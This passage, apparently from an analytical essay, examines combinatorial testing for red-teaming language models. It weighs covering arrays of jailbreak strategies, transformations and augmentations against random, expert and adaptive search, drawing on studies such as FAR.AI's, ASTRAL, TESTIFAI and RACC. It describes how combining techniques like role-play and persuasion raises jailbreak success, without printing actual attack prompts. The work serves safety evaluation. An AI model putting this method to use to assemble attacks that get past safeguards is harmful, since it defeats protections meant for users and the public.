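Three-way coverage takes at least 23 × 18 × 7 = 2,898 tests, one for each combination of strategy, transformation and follow-up. A similar method achieves this minimum too. The tester only has to turn each augmentation on at least once and off at least once within the seven tests for each strategy-transformation pair.

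FAR.AI's first stage tested each variant on 40 requests. At that rate, the two-way array would take 16,560 prompts per model and the three-way array 115,920, compared with 40,000 for the 1,000 random variants. Judging by the reported average costs per jailbreak, the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a three-way array might cost around $11,000 and $15,000 respectively. An AI company could afford that, though perhaps not every outside tester could.

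If a coin flip decided whether to include each augmentation, an average test would contain 10.5 of them, and one bad augmentation could make the model refuse a pair of techniques that would otherwise succeed. Software testers call this masking. The array would count the pair as covered even though the test hid its effect.

The tester can reduce masking by using fewer augmentations per test. The 21 augmentations form 210 pairs, and 70 groups of three can contain each pair exactly once. A 414-test array has room for all 70 groups, so it can still cover every pair of values with only three augmentations turned on in each test. These tests would also look more like attacks people write by hand.

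### What 1,000 random variants leave out

FAR.AI spread its random variants evenly over the core strategies, which gives each strategy about 43.5 variants. Assume that the software chose uniformly among all 18 transformation options, counting "none" as one of them. The chance that a given strategy never met a given transformation is then

(17/18)^43.5 ≈ 8.3%,

so about 34 of the 414 strategy-transformation pairs would be missing. The result depends on the assumption. If half of the variants had no transformation, about 107 pairs would be missing.

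Under the first assumption, the overall two-way coverage is still about 99%, because the random variants include nearly all of the other 3,143 value pairs. That percentage does not show that nearly all the missing pairs are strategy-transformation pairs, for which coverage is 92%. Random sampling would need about 3,600 variants, almost nine times as many as the array, to have a 95% chance of including every strategy-transformation pair.

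Random variants cover more of the larger combinations than the two-way array does, because there are 1,000 of them and only 414 tests in the array. Of the 2,898 combinations of strategy, transformation and follow-up, the random variants would miss about 71%, while the array must miss at least 86%.

Random sampling can also put an upper limit on the share of variants that work, such as FAR.AI's limit of about 0.3% for the strongest models. The same calculation does not apply to a covering array, because its tests are not independent random draws.

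But 0.3% still leaves room for a serious weakness. A single strategy-transformation pair accounts for 1/414 of the variants, or 0.24%, so one pair could break Claude Fable 5 every time, whatever else was in the prompt, and random testing could still have missed it. A two-way array would always include that pair.

### How many attempts each combination needs

A language model may refuse an attack on one attempt and comply on the next, so testing each combination once is not enough. If a combination succeeds with probability p per attempt, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs

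K ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

independent attempts. For a success rate of 5%, this is 59.

The tester needs more attempts if the judge misses some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so if a combination works on 5% of requests, the judge would detect a success in only 3.8% of attempts, and the tester would need 77 attempts. In biology, where the judge missed a third, the tester would need 89. Each attempt should use a different request, because the combination may fail on a particular request however often the tester repeats it.

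More attempts also produce more false alarms. The same judge marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so 77 failed attempts have about an 83% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Running the whole two-way array with 77 attempts per test would take 31,878 attempts and produce more than 700 false alarms even if the model never complied. Someone would have to read those responses, or at least repeat the attacks that produced them. FAR.AI's false alarm rate was highest in chemistry, at 7.6%, and the check found no false alarms in biology or cyber.

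Repeating one test 77 times doesn't address masking, because an augmentation that spoils the attack would spoil it every time. It is better to build four arrays with different augmentations and run each test on about 20 requests. This takes 33,120 attempts, slightly more than before, and tries each strategy-transformation pair in four different settings.

A successful test in the array still doesn't show which techniques caused the success, because it contains 276 pairs. Ruling out pairs that also appear in failed tests is unreliable, since a pair that works 20% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing eight times in a row. It is safer to remove techniques from the successful attack one at a time and measure the success rate after each removal.

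### Combinatorial tests of ordinary questions

The first uses of combinatorial testing on language models did not involve attacks. Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2023), in *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, treated each word of a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as the values. Three words with three options each give 27 possible sentences, but nine can include every pair of options. They applied the method to questions from BoolQ, a public yes-or-no dataset, and ran the reworded questions on T5 and LLaMA.

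The method assumes that the correct answer stays the same after any substitution. But two synonyms that each fit the sentence can change its meaning when used together, and the test would then count a correct answer as an error. Combined attacks have the same risk, since several rewrites can gradually turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options appear in a different order. They used a sequence covering array of six orders instead of all 24 possible ones, and compared the model's answers with its answer to the original question. The questions came from eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge.

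At least one reordering changed the answer for 21% of marketing questions and 98% of algebra questions, with the other subjects in between. On four subjects, the researchers also tried all 23 alternative orders. The six-order array found 78% to 100% of the questions whose answers changed in this exhaustive test. In business ethics, it found 63 of 70.

This is encouraging for an array with about a quarter of the tests, but the study did not compare it with six random orders, which might have done as well. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same ordering, so some of the changes had nothing to do with order. In algebra, the model answered only 21% of the original questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing. A model that guessed at random would change its answer at least once in six tries on almost every question.

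They conclude that arrays for language models may have to include each combination several times, and that researchers still need to find out how many repetitions are enough. They also cite Perko and colleagues, who used pairwise combinations to vary medical prompts. None of these studies tested attacks.

### Safety prompts in ASTRAL

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) came closer to red-teaming. Its software writes unsafe prompts by combining three factors: 14 harm categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. The styles include slang, misspellings and role-play, and the persuasion techniques include citing an authority and presenting false facts. A full set has three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, or 1,260 in total.

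The ASTRAL experiment used a full factorial design with repetition, running all 420 combinations. The researchers say ASTRAL can use pairwise or three-way arrays when there are too many factors, but they didn't use one here. An array of 84 tests, a fifth of the full set, would have covered every pair. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a smaller array would have missed.

The best version of ASTRAL drew 1,126 unsafe responses from seven models, or about 13% of attempts. On five of the models, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions produced more than twice as many unsafe responses as an equal number of prompts from BeaverTails, the public question-and-answer dataset. Much of this gain may have come from how the software wrote the prompts. For each harm category, the model that wrote them had 20 example prompts that had already produced unsafe responses, and the best version also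 searched recent news. A fair test of coverage would give the same model randomly chosen combinations to write prompts from and compare the results.

Errors by the judge, GPT-3.5, also make the smaller counts hard to interpret. In a separate check, it wrongly flagged 2.4% of safe responses, which would mean about 30 false alarms in 1,260 safe responses. Two versions of ASTRAL found 21 and 54 apparent failures on Llama 2, so most of these could be false alarms.

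Role-play was the most effective style on four or five of the seven models, depending on the version, while no persuasion technique stood out. Ugarte and colleagues report results only for one factor at a time, although the data contain 42 prompts per model for each pair of style and persuasion technique, which would be enough to detect a large interaction.

The study deliberately excluded jailbreaks, on the grounds that ordinary users do not write such prompts. Some of ASTRAL's styles are also common attack techniques, so the distinction is not sharp.

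*STELLAR* (2026) directly compares combinatorial testing with search. Its testing system searches for prompts likely to produce failures, and its safety experiments compare that system with random search, ASTRAL and a method based on combinations of four features. The features are properties of test questions, and complete coverage of STELLAR's larger feature set was infeasible. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) measures how fully a test set covers the space of unsafe situations for AI agents that use software tools. Its scenarios involve users with benign or ambiguous aims, so it does not test attacks either.

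None of these studies built a covering array from jailbreak techniques and ran it against a model, and a search of recent preprints found no other study that did. Companies may have done so without publishing the results.

### Predicting larger combinations from pairs

Testers could skip most larger combinations of techniques if they could predict the results from tests of single techniques and pairs. Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, tried this kind of prediction with ordinary disturbances to a model's input, such as blur in a photograph or typing errors in a sentence. Their main experiments combined three disturbances, each at six levels from none to severe, giving 216 combinations. They ran the 91 combinations with at most two disturbances and trained a statistical model on the results to predict the other 125.

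The simplest prediction assumes that the disturbances act independently. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time under one disturbance and 80% under another, it should be correct 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time under both. This is the same calculation as for trying two attack techniques in turn, with correct answers in place of refusals. The trained model can also learn from pairs that don't follow this rule.

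More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. That figure includes the combinations used for training, which are easier to predict. When combinations were grouped, the error stayed below 11 points even in the group containing only untested three-way combinations. Arif and colleagues report 60% to 80% fewer model runs than exhaustive testing. The reduction was 58% on the only language task, in which a small model judged whether two questions meant the same thing.

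This is the best evidence here that small combinations can predict larger ones in AI models, but four of the five tasks used images and none involved attacks. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may fail when a third disturbance changes how the first two interact. Chowdhury and colleagues found such a change in role-play jailbreaks, where the interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions was 35.0 points without a persona and −9.2 points with one. Assuming the same 35.0-point interaction with a persona would overestimate the success rate of the full role-play by about 44 points.

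Adding a modest number of three-way tests improved TestifAI's predictions. A red team could do the same by running a two-way array, predicting the success rates of some triples, and testing a random sample of those triples to see how far off the predictions are.

### Coverage inside the model

Another approach measures coverage by what happens inside the model, so the tester doesn't need a list of techniques. It began with neuron coverage, which counts how many of a neural network's units a test set activates. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that many such measures require too much computation for language models. Storing the internal states for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. The practical measures differed between jailbreaks and normal queries, and a detector based on internal activations classified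 the two with an average accuracy of 93.61%.

A measure that distinguishes jailbreaks from normal queries may still be a poor guide to test quality. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adding harmless prompts to one test set raised the average neuron-level score by 43.3%, compared with 12.9% for adding successful jailbreaks, so a tester who maximised this score would collect harmless prompts.

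RACC instead looks for directions in the model's internal states along which harmful prompts differ most from one another. The researchers find 64 such directions using 100 harmful prompts and then measure which ones a test set activates. One of the six RACC measures is a form of pairwise coverage:

pairwise coverage = (pairs of directions that at least one prompt activates together) / (all pairs of directions).

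Sixty-four directions form 2,016 pairs. On the same test set as before, adding harmless prompts raised the average of the six measures by 2.7%, and adding successful jailbreaks raised it by 17.9%.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues also used RACC to choose jailbreak prompts from pools in which 70% of the attempts had failed. The half of each pool chosen by the RACC methods contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 88.7 for neuron coverage. On a scale where a random order would score about 0.5, RACC scored 0.66 to 0.70 and neuron coverage scored 0.56. The gain is useful, but a tester following RACC would still run many failed attacks.

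The pairwise measure was less reliable than the average. On Qwen, one of the three main models, ordinary harmful prompts already activated almost all the pairs, so better prompts could hardly score higher. On Llama, the group of measures that includes the pairwise one found 74 successful attacks, compared with 72 for neuron coverage.

RACC's internal directions do not correspond to named techniques, so a tester who finds a pair missing does not know what to write next, unlike a tester whose covering array lacks role-play with translation. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, so an outside tester could not use it on Claude or GPT models. The researchers tested it on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

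### Random, expert and adaptive choice

The methods answer different questions about a model.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | An upper limit on the share of combinations that work | Can leave whole pairs untested |
| Expert choice | Whether a skilled person finds working attacks | Avoids techniques the expert expects to fail |
| Adaptive search | That a particular attack works, even on a well-defended model | Says little about combinations it did not try |
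| Covering array | Which small combinations testers tried | Omits unlisted techniques and many larger combinations |
| Internal coverage | How varied the model's internal responses are | Needs access to the model, and gaps are hard to interpret |

One objection to covering arrays is that they fix the tests in advance, while a real attacker can read each response and change the next attempt. Timm and colleagues note that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, and their expert did far better than random choice. A tester with a limited budget who only wants to find as many jailbreaks as possible should probably use an expert or an adaptive search before an array.

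However, the results of such a search don't reliably show what remains untested. A search that finds a successful role-play early may use the rest of its budget on variations of it and never try most of the 414 strategy-transformation pairs. Testers could run a two-way array first and start the search from the combinations that came closest to working. This seems sensible, but it needs to be compared directly with giving the whole budget to the search.

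### Whether pairs and triples are enough

The interaction rule justifies using covering arrays to test ordinary software, but nobody has established such a rule for jailbreaks. To establish one, researchers would have to take many successful attacks, remove the unnecessary techniques from each, and count those that remained. The 385 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert found on Grok 4.5 would be a good place to start.

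Even then, the count would depend on how the researchers define success. If a plain request succeeds 1% of the time and each added technique triples the odds of success, the techniques do not interact on the log-odds scale.

| Number of techniques | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21.4% |
| 4 | 45.0% |
| 5 | 71.1% |
| 6 | 88.0% |

At FAR.AI's threshold of 75%, this jailbreak needs six techniques, so a tester who tried only pairs would record no jailbreak. At a threshold of 5%, it needs two. The pair's 8.3% success rate would be an early sign of the larger weakness, and with a perfect judge, 35 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Testers using small combinations should therefore record partial success rates and follow up on the higher ones.

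This does not help with a jailbreak that works only when five or six specific techniques are combined. A two-way array would include that combination only by luck, while an attacker who searches long enough may find it.

### Techniques without a fixed list of values

A browser setting has a known list of options, but a role-play can be written in endless ways. Two role-plays can differ more in effect than a role-play and a false claim of authority. If the array contains only one version of each technique, "covered" means only that the tester tried that version. TestifAI has a similar limitation, since it works only when the tester can divide a disturbance into meaningful levels.

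FAR.AI's approach deals with part of this problem. Timm and colleagues collected techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, then usually rewrote them, because companies often block widely shared prompts word for word. A tester could also write several versions of each technique and use a different one each time the technique appears. The results would then apply to the technique more generally, and large differences between versions would show that the technique should be split into several values.

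The list will also be incomplete, because people keep inventing techniques, but adding a new one to an array takes few extra tests. Pairing a new augmentation with every value of every other factor takes 23 tests, one for each core strategy. A new transformation also takes 23, and a new core strategy takes 18.

The coverage percentage is a bad way to tell when an update is due. Without those 23 tests, the old array would still cover 97.6% of the value pairs in the enlarged list even though nobody had tried the new augmentation, because every existing test counts as a test with it off.

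### Coverage and safety

The coverage percentage describes only the testing. A model can fail every test in an array with 100% coverage, so the percentage has to appear next to the attack success rates. Even when every attack fails, the result applies only to the listed techniques, the wordings and requests that the testers used, and weaknesses common enough to appear in that number of attempts.

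Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI propose a minimum standard for safeguards, under which models should resist known or easily discovered attacks built from their list of techniques. Here too, failing shows that a model lacks good protection, but passing does not guarantee that it is secure. A covering array could make the standard more precise by specifying which combinations of techniques a model has to resist.

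Developers might then train their models on the combinations in the array. That would be useful if the models learned to resist the techniques in general, but they might learn only to recognise particular prompts. Ugarte and colleagues raise this concern about public safety benchmarks, whose prompts can end up in the training data of later models. Testers can publish the array but keep the wordings private, and write new wordings for each round. If attacks succeed much more often with the new wordings, the model has probably learned the old prompts.
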